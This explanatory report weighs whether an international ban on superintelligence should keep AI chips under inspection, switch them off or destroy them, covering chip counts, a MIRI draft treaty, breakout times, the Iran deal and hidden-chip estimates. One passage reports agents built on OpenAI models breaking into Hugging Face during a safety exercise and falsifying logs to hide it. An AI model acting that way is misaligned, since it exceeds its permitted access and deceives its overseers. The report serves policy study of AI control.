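# Destroying or keeping the world's AI chips under a ban on superintelligence

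## The existing chips and the choices a ban leaves open

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Data centres around the world hold many millions of them, and building a more powerful AI system requires a great number. Proposals for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, therefore rely heavily on controlling the chips. No such ban is in force. If governments agreed on one, they would have to decide what happens to the existing chips. Owners might keep using them under inspection, switch them off, or destroy them.

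### What the chips do and why a ban would work through them

*AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI chips as chips that are fast and efficient at AI calculations at the expense of other calculations. AI calculations are used for training, which makes or changes a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

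Training a frontier model takes many chips because it requires so many operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 16 H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 operations. At the same rate, 16 chips would need a thousand years for that run, and finishing it in a hundred days would take nearly 60,000 chips. Developers have reached such scales partly by buying better chips and running them for longer, but IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes the largest share of the growth in training compute,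 about 40 per cent, to the use of more chips.

Chips are also much easier to find and count than software, which anyone can copy. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Scher and colleagues point to other bottlenecks: Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory they need. China's emerging domestic supply chain is an exception, as the draft acknowledges.

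Controlling chips becomes less effective if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in a little under six years a developer could match the capability of a training run the size of Grok 4's with 10^24 operations. Their draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as hardware.

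### How many chips there are and who owns them

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the installed stock, meaning all AI chips made so far and still usable, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and puts the chips' power demand at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

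The stock has grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and that the capacity manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If about 13 million of the 20 million were new in 2025, the same growth would add about 33 million in 2026 and take the total past 50 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but one supplier's deliveries make it believable. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips shipped through Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

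All these totals are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent intervals that mostly span a factor of two, relies on nominal specifications, and does not subtract retired chips. It counts chips on delivery, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American firms. The share located in China is somewhat larger. Epoch AI's import data suggest that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and 72 per cent in the United States. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI quotes one estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which is a tiny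 fraction of the world's stock but would be a large number for one secret project.

The companies that build the most advanced models mostly rent chips or use a parent company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five of them at the end of 2025: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total about 6 million, or three tenths of the stock. The rest run tasks such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts, or serve smaller cloud customers. If every declared chip were destroyed, American firms would therefore lose far more than Chinese ones, and many services that have little to do with superintelligence would shut down.

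### A draft ban and its rivals

The MIRI draft shows how a ban could work while the chips still exist. It centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, which would each hold a veto on an Executive Council. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no approval. Further training of models that predate the agreement may not exceed 10^23 operations. These limits are strict by present standards, because Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

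The rules for hardware follow from those limits. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, whether in one building or networked closely enough to work together, must be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. States have 120 days to gather and register these clusters, and must update the register every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals, and anyone cheating with a cluster below the threshold would need two years to reach the prohibited amount of training. A lower threshold would be safer in theory, but inspectors would struggle to find such small clusters.

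Governments need not take ownership of the chips. A large data centre can stay where it is and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can still use existing models safely.

They also list the main alternatives to a halt. One is for governments to license and regulate AI development. Another is to give defenders early access to powerful AI, so that society can withstand its misuse. A third is to replace the race between companies and states with a joint international project. The fourth is for one side to race ahead while slowing its opponents. All four leave large numbers of chips running, so the question of destroying them comes up only under a halt.

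### Defectors, breakout and reconstitution

Three kinds of party, all called "defectors" here, could defeat a ban. A member may cheat in secret, using chips it never declared. A member may leave openly. MIRI's *Summary* describes a 12-month withdrawal period in which the other parties may make sure that the departing member keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence, but a government determined to build it might not wait for the period to end. A state that never joined may also build what the ban forbids.

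Breakout time is the time between deciding to defect from the ban and having a dangerous AI system. It includes getting enough working chips, doing any missing research, and training the system. If the chips are already in place, training can be short. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Running at half speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, the site would pass their threshold for prohibited training in 24 minutes and could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about eight days. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so these figures measure the hardware's speed and do not predict breakout time.

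Reconstitution time is the time needed to rebuild a destroyed stock of chips to a given size. It adds to the breakout time of anyone who has to start again from nothing, but not to that of a cheat who has hidden enough chips to break out. Much of the disagreement about destroying chips comes from this difference.

### From inspected use to destruction

The choices differ mainly in how quickly someone could undo them.

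Permitted use under inspection is the easiest choice to reverse, because the chips are already running. The MIRI draft lets inspectors use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. It also lets them cap the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth than inference, so chips with slow connections could still run models but could hardly train large ones unless someone installed faster cables.

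Inference is a weak point for inspection because, as Scher and colleagues concede, checking for new training is much easier than checking that an existing model is doing nothing dangerous. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose that problem, but this judgement has since become harder to defend. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The incident was a long way from superintelligence, but it involved running models, not training them, so an inspector who looked only for large training runs would have missed it.

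A stricter regime would have owners switch the chips off and let inspectors seal them. The draft already requires a shutdown wherever inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent for sealing, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Seals reveal tampering, but they do not stop a government from breaking them openly. If the building, power supply and network are intact, restarting the chips would probably take days or weeks.

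Parties could go further and disable the chips reversibly, for example by removing the networking equipment and storing it in another country. The draft also mentions remote deactivation by the Executive Council. How long such measures last depends on who has the missing parts or the codes, and on whether the owner can make substitutes. Because an owner may exaggerate the damage, the draft treats a broken chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction.

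Verified destruction makes chips permanently unusable and lets other parties confirm it. Under the draft, officials would watch the destruction, issue a certificate and forbid the salvage of components. The great practical advantage is that inspectors do this only once for each chip, whereas they would have to monitor a retained stock for as long as the ban lasts. However, the certificate covers only the chips that the owner presented. Parties could also combine the choices by keeping a small reserve or by replacing the chips that can train large models with less capable ones.

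A regime that keeps its chips may still destroy some of them in a crisis. Scher and colleagues write that gathering the chips in known places makes them easier to disable if a party keeps breaking the agreement. The nearly identical commentary on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the word "destroy" in its version of that sentence.

What to do with the chip factories is a separate decision from what to do with existing chips, and it can matter more. If production in 2026 runs at about 33 million H100-equivalents, factories left alone could replace the entire end-of-2025 stock in about seven months. The MIRI draft would keep the factories open under monitoring, halt production wherever monitoring is not feasible, and let the Executive Council cap annual output so that no party builds up a surplus for a breakout. Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new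 AI chips, which would make diversion less likely but give up the benefits of the new hardware.

### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between Washington and Beijing have not addressed any of these choices. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The American side calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", but CBS News reported that the White House uses that phrase in place of "artificial intelligence". The name therefore does not indicate a plan to limit superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next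 round due in November.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which added that the details of the incident channel were still undecided. Bessent said both men wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

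The second stage of MIRI's path to a treaty includes secure channels between senior officials, regular disclosure of each side's hardware, and advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations on verifiable limits come only after that. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that the U.S.-China relationship allows for now. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

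## What destruction commits a state to

The case for destroying chips begins with the fact that a government signing a ban cannot guarantee its successors will comply, and no court can force a great power to do so. Later leaders cannot restore shredded chips, so destroying them might make a promise believable when a signature would not.

### Promises that other states can believe

A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it even after breaking it becomes attractive. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by binding itself, because others then stop expecting it to give way. In the standard example, an army burns the bridge behind it, and the enemy stops expecting it to retreat even if its general still wants to.

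States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that when states may be unable to hold themselves to an agreement and can gain by breaking it, one of them may prefer war even though a settlement would leave both better off. He traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic ground such as the Golan Heights to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

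A small example built on his bargaining model shows why speed matters. Two equally strong states are dividing something worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8, so war is worth 0.4 to each, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. If one state's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent by next year, it could then expect 0.64 from a war and would accept nothing less. The other state would get at most 0.36, so it does better by fighting now for 0.4. If the chance would rise only to 60 per cent, the declining state could still keep up to 0.52 next year and would have no reason to attack. When the future matters much more than the current year, the declining state has a reason to attack if its rival's chance of winning will jump by more than d/(1−d), where d is the share that a war would destroy, which gives a threshold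 of 25 percentage points in this example.

The rising state cannot solve this by promising restraint, because both sides know the promise will be worthless once that state dominates, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it. A ban would lower that risk only if its members could not return to the race quickly.

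### Ability, intent and successors

Most directly, a state that destroys its AI chips physically cannot train a large model until it gets more. This constraint lasts for the reconstitution time, whether or not the state's leaders are sincere about the ban.

Other states may also infer something about a government's intentions from its destruction of chips, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains that a statement carries no information if a state would make it regardless of its real plans. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and German leaders largely ignored the warning because they expected Russia to bluster in any case. A signal is informative only if sending it requires a sacrifice that would deter a less committed state. Scrapping a million H100s at about $30,000 each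 is expensive. But a state with a secret project running on undeclared chips could also scrap its declared ones. It would lose the same money, and it might gain far more because its rivals would be disarming too.

Opening the country to inspectors would be more informative, because it hurts a cheating state much more than an honest one. The MIRI draft requires a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling a challenge inspection. But the United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

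The third possible effect is on later governments. They can repeal laws and leave treaties, as the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, 32 years after signing it. If the chips have been destroyed, a later government can still rebuild, but it has to pay for new chips and wait for them to be made.

Scher and colleagues try to bind successors more tightly. During its 12-month notice period, a withdrawing state would have to place its chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties, and that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They also suggest stronger measures that are not in their draft. The United States and China could install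 switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working. Either measure would postpone the destruction until a state withdrew.

### The argument, premise by premise

Destruction is a commitment meant to address the parties' fear that a member will later change its mind. Its value depends on that member being able to act quickly with the existing chips but only slowly without them, and on a slow attempt giving the others time to stop it.

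The treaty withdrawals show that the fear is real, but it is not the parties' only one. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Destroying the declared chips does nothing to settle that suspicion.

The hardware figures support the argument about speed, since one large data centre could pass the draft's limit on training in under half an hour. But a state that restarted its chips would still have to build a superintelligence, and if that takes ideas nobody has yet had, the research may take up most of the breakout time. Having kept the chips would shorten that work, because researchers need them for experiments.

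After destruction, the return could take anywhere from months to more than a decade, depending on the chip factories. The final premise holds only if other states notice the attempt and are willing to act. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than three years to respond and did not stop it.

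### How long rebuilding would take

Destruction is irreversible only to a degree, and the natural measure of that degree is the time it would take to replace the chips. If factories made as many chips in a year as the world already had, and governments destroyed every chip but left the factories running, the stock would be back after one year.

The stock of chips would be rebuilt sooner if output were growing. Let S be the stock, F the yearly rate of output at the moment of destruction, and g the factor by which that rate grows each year. Rebuilding then takes ln(1 + (S/F) ln g) / ln g years. If the stock equals one year's output (S = F) and g is 2.5, roughly the growth that Epoch AI has found since 2024, rebuilding takes 0.71 years, or eight and a half months.

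The real situation is close to this example. If the growth in Epoch AI's figures continues, the stock will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and factories will then be making about 50 million a year. They could replace the whole stock in about nine months if their output kept growing, or in a little over a year if it stayed at that rate.

A defector would need to replace only part of the stock. Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take about 60,000 chips, which the world's factories would make in under 11 hours at a rate of 50 million a year. A country with one per cent of that output would need about six weeks. Destroying chips while the factories run would therefore cause very little delay for any state that has its own factories or can buy from a state that does.

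Limiting production changes the result. If chips last five years, for instance, and factories may only replace those that wear out, annual output is a fifth of the stock and a full rebuild takes five years. The limit would have to cover machinery as well as output, because a government that has left the ban can run idle production lines at full speed. The MIRI draft is accordingly stricter about selling chip-making equipment than about selling chips, which typically last only a few years. If production ended altogether, chips kept in use would still wear out within a few years, and destroying them would only bring that loss forward.

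The longest estimates of rebuilding time assume that governments shut down the factories as well as the chips. Scher and colleagues write that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that replicating the supply chain would probably take even an advanced country over a decade. One obstacle it mentions is ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

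These are judgements, and neither work shows a calculation behind them. They are also not independent, since MIRI's technical governance team helped with both works. A decade is more plausible for a country that has never made such machines than for the Netherlands or Taiwan, where people who have built them could try again.

### What would be left

Those people are one of several things that would remain after the chips were destroyed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, based partly on the contributor lists of published models. The leading hardware companies employ about a million people, though perhaps only a few thousand of them are crucial. Skills fade without practice, but that takes years. After the Cold War, the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, partly because dismantling weapons did not remove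 the knowledge of how to build them.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also survive. Owners can delete the weights of private models under supervision, but nobody can recall models that developers have released openly. Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, so some of these open models would still run on ordinary computers. A defector who rebuilt a modest number of chips would start from the best surviving model instead of training one from scratch.

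Published algorithms also remain after the chips are destroyed, and secret research might improve them. If their efficiency kept tripling each year, work that takes 60,000 chips today would take about 2,200 after three years. The decade estimate is for rebuilding infrastructure like today's, so it is a weaker guide to how long a defector would need if a small fraction of that infrastructure were enough.

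### Why the MIRI draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues address the objection that their draft agreement leaves breakout time too short. They accept that a country with AI chips might move quickly and leave others little time to respond, but say the draft balances political viability against effectiveness. They add that it may not strike the best balance.

Keeping the chips preserves the use of existing models and gives countries a reason to join the ban, because members may own and make AI chips under supervision and outsiders may not. The authors are optimistic that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, would stop rogue states even while the chips exist. They think gathering the chips in monitored facilities is the only feasible option for now, short of destroying them all, because the security features in current chips are too weak for remote supervision.

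This reply holds only if inspectors can tell permitted use from forbidden use and governments can respond within a short breakout time. The authors expect the agreement to suffice if states adopt it soon, but warn that technical change could undermine it. Their case for keeping the chips is therefore weaker if a ban comes so late that simply running a model already helps with AI research. A government that agreed with everything else in the draft might still prefer to destroy the chips if it doubted the inspectors.

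### Checking that chips are gone

Verification would start with the register in the MIRI draft, which lists the type and number of chips in each declared cluster, with serial numbers where available. Domestic authorities would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and foreign inspectors could check samples. The draft's technical body could demand custody records for any chip that moved, to prevent anyone from swapping chips on the way to destruction.

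An owner might still present decoys, such as dead chips or cheap boards with copied serial numbers. Inspectors could catch these by switching chips on and running a known workload before shredding them. They would only need to test a random sample. If one chip in a hundred is fake, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If a state had put 60,000 decoys among 50 million chips, inspectors would need to test about 2,500 to have the same chance of finding one.

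Chips that never reach the site are harder to deal with. A one per cent error in a count of 50 million chips is 500,000 chips, enough for eight projects of the size just described. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Hidden chips would matter more as states destroyed the declared ones.

Older treaties covered objects that were easier to count than AI chips. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to be scrapped by name, and a spare battleship would have been hard to hide. Chemical weapons are a closer comparison because they are small and numerous. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

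Closing chip factories would require longer supervision than shredding chips. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed inspections of former missile production sites for 13 years. Inspectors at the gates could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases X-ray it. A chip fits in a coat pocket, so gate checks at a chip factory would be much less effective.

### Who goes first

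A state that destroys its chips first is exposed until the others follow. In Powell's theory, destruction by one side alone causes the rapid shift in power that makes war attractive. The usual remedy is to destroy the chips in stages, with each stage depending on the last. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy one per cent of their main stocks within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within ten. The United States finished in 2023, sixteen years late, though shredding chips should be much quicker than disposing of nerve agent.

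The first dispute over destroying chips in stages would be about what counts as a matching stage. If the world's stock is 53 million and the shares resemble those in Epoch AI's sales data, about 38 million are in the United States and 5 million in China. If both countries destroyed equal numbers, China would have none left while the United States still had more than 30 million. If they destroyed equal percentages, each round of five per cent would destroy 1.9 million American chips and about 265,000 Chinese ones. If China refused to continue after the first round, the United States would have lost a twentieth of its stock and would still be far ahead. Chinese negotiators might object that proportional cuts preserve a sevenfold American lead until the final round.

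Destroying chips in equal percentages also becomes riskier near the end. Going from 40 million chips to 20 million hardly affects a state's ability to train a large model, but the last hundred thousand may determine whether it can train one at all. The parties would probably want smaller final rounds and simultaneous destruction, with each side's officials present at the other's sites.

Destroying chips over a long schedule would give states more opportunity to hide them. Scher and colleagues consider registering chips in stages, with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, and point out that this has the same problem. The parties would therefore do better to register and seal all the chips first and then destroy them in rounds.

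### The Iran deal as a test

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (JCPOA) combined measures that were reversible to different degrees. The US government estimated that the agreement would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to abandon them. The International Atomic Energy Agency documented the reversals in its reports.

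| What Iran did under the deal | What happened after May 2018 |
|---|---|
| Cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104 and stored the surplus under monitoring | Began reinstalling some advanced machines in September 2019, after 16 months |
| Shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and accepted a limit of 300 kilograms | Passed the limit in July 2019, after 14 months; held more than 9 tonnes of enriched uranium by May 2025 |
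| Removed the core vessel of the Arak reactor and filled its openings with concrete | Had still not started the reactor when Israel bombed the site in June 2025, after seven years |

Most of the delay before the first two reversals was political. Iran announced in May 2019 that it would stop observing some limits. It passed the uranium limit less than two months later and was reinstalling centrifuges within four months. Storage under seal had kept them almost ready for use.

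The uranium shipment was like destroying chips while the factories that make them keep running. It removed the material for good, but Iran kept the machines that made it. Rebuilding a comparable mass took about six years, but the danger returned much sooner because Iran was enriching to higher levels, reaching 60 per cent in April 2021. In July 2024 the American secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

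Iran's Arak reactor is the closest case to permanent destruction, but it doesn't clearly show whether destruction lasts, because Iran was redesigning the reactor with foreign help and made no all-out attempt to restore the old core. In January 2019 its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like those it filled with concrete. Inspectors could confirm what had happened to the original tubes without knowing that the spares existed.

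The American side of the bargain was relief from sanctions, which involved nothing physical, and a new president ended it with a signature. Other governments used the time that the deal had gained to answer Iran's expansion with years of sanctions and talks. Israel bombed the nuclear sites in June 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that American strikes followed nine days later.

### A pause measured in breakout time

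In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, one advocate of an AI pause proposed copying the Iran deal's design. The pause would keep every developer, even a skilled team with ample resources, at least two to three years away from dangerous AI, meaning a system that can improve itself without human help or one that can enable attacks with biological weapons. It would not fix a capability or a number of chips in advance.

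The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran one year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The proposal asks for three years because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. Better models help to build their successors, while having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up enriching the rest. With a three-year target, governments might still have one year to act if an estimate is wrong.

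Regulators could reach the target by restricting chips, models or both. Deleting the most capable models would set everyone back by at most six to eight months, which is the proposal's estimate of how far the best openly released models lag behind. The proposal would delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's most advanced models. If regulators allowed a more capable model, they would have to allow fewer chips, and they would have to tighten the limits again if somebody leaked a better algorithm.

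By a rough calculation, a regime would have to limit each developer to a little over 5,000 H100s running at half speed to make a training run the size of Grok 4's take three years. If dangerous AI took a hundred times as much computation, the limit would be about half a million. Nobody knows how much computation dangerous AI would take, so experts could disagree widely about how many chips to destroy.

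Destruction alone would not meet the target while factories stayed open, since they could replace the entire stock within about a year. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might together exceed the target several times over, although algorithmic progress would reduce the margin. Destruction is also hard to adjust if the target changes, because officials could destroy more chips if the estimated breakout time fell but could not restore any if it rose.

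## What hidden chips are worth once the others are gone

A target for breakout time applies only to developers whose chips regulators know about. A state with hidden chips could break out sooner, and destroying all declared chips would change one part of its position but not another.

### Absolute and relative capacity

A defector's absolute capacity is how soon it could build something dangerous with its chips, and its relative capacity is its share of the world's computing power. Suppose a state has hidden 300,000 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 per cent. If all members then destroy their declared chips, the state still cannot train a model any sooner, but its share rises to nearly 100 per cent. The share would not quite reach 100 per cent because the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 chips outside the register and other states might be cheating too. Two states with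 equal hidden stocks would each hold about half without knowing it.

Whether absolute or relative computing capacity matters more depends on why superintelligence is dangerous. Scher and colleagues worry most about systems that nobody can control, which they think would plausibly cause human extinction. If that is the danger, absolute capacity matters more, because a project with 300,000 chips is equally dangerous whether it has 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power or all of it. Destroying the other 19.7 million chips is then a clear gain, because any of their owners might also have broken the ban.

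Another fear is that a government will keep control of its AI and use it to overpower its rivals. Its chances of doing so depend heavily on relative capacity. While the declared chips exist, a cheating government faces rivals that can run many more copies of the best lawful models and could restart training if they discovered the project. Once those chips are gone, even a modest system might give the cheat a lead that the others could not close until they rebuilt their stock. Absolute and relative capacity both matter for misuse such as a cyberattack, because the attacker needs a certain amount of computing power and the damage also depends on what the defenders can run.

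Someone who fears only uncontrollable AI still has a reason to care about each state's share of the chips, because that share affects the incentive to cheat. A leader who expects to lose control of a superintelligence has no reason to build one, however large his share. But if he expects to stay in control, he has more to gain from cheating when nobody else has any chips, so a plan to destroy the world's chips could lead more states to hide some.

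### How many chips could stay hidden

In its treaty commentary on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, MIRI says that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy for inspectors to find from their buildings and power draw, and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100, but it gives no detection rates.

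*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, is more cautious about states that deliberately conceal a site. It argues that nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. The paper also counts chips to set a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too. That leaves on the order of a million chips, or about 5 per cent, unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could still be larger, because knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. A government that controlled the owner could move chips out of a known data centre before the ban began.

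Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at that time. Many of these chips presumably serve ordinary customers, and Beijing could find and declare them if it wanted to. But because the manufacturers' records do not show where the chips went, Beijing could also leave them out of its declaration with little risk that foreign sales data would contradict it.

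A state that cheated could spread its chips across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and more efficient chips would need less for the same work. Some of the newest chips require liquid cooling, which might look unusual from outside, but according to the paper, a state could probably hide that fairly easily. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres.

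Hiding 300,000 H100s this way would take 60 sites drawing a total of 360 megawatts. Each would be harder to notice than one large site, but finding any one of them could expose the project. If each site independently had a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed for a year, there would be a 55 per cent chance that all 60 did. If each site's chance were 95 per cent, the chance for all 60 would fall to 5 per cent.

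Splitting a training run across many smaller clusters used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are increasingly succeeding at it, which makes inspections harder. Inspectors could combine infrared satellite images with news reports and social media posts about suspicious building work, then visit the site. They would also have to check declared data centres for hidden rooms.

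Destroying the declared chips would make part of the search for hidden ones easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, and groups the methods for finding covert projects separately from those for checking what declared chips are doing. With no declared chips left to check, inspectors could concentrate on covert projects. Any large cluster of AI chips would be a violation, whatever it was used for, and a cheat could no longer claim that its spare parts and technicians belonged to a lawful data centre.

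The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how many chips a determined state could hide. Its Plan A, published in July 2026 as part of a scenario called AI 2040, proposes that the United States and China control AI jointly, keeping the chips in monitored data centres and letting lawful AI improve under a shared ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the group estimates the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of those are in giant data centres that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

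The group's supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both countries carry out their plans competently. The 80 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total, so a hidden 1.5 per cent, just above the top of the range, is a pessimistic figure by the group's own estimate. The group's members had different intuitions about the model and remain very uncertain. A long public negotiation would also give a cheat more time to prepare than the year the model assumes.

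### What a hidden stock could train

Training time follows from a simple formula:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 running at half its rated 8-bit speed performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 300,000 of them perform 3×10^20. At that rate, a training run of 5×10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 19 days. If slow connections between scattered sites halved the useful speed, the run would take about 39 days.

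By the end of 2026, 1.5 per cent of the projected stock would be about 800,000 chips, enough to finish the run in a week.

So a cheat with 300,000 chips could repeat the Grok 4 run about 19 times a year. That would be a flagrant breach of the ban, but neither Grok 4 nor the stronger models that followed it are superintelligent. If training a superintelligence took a thousand times as many operations as Grok 4 did, the run would last 53 years on the same chips.

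### Why the AI Futures Project expects a decade

According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a state using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce far more capable successors. That estimate includes the time needed to discover how to build systems that nobody has built, whereas the 19 days cover only repeating a run that somebody has already worked out.

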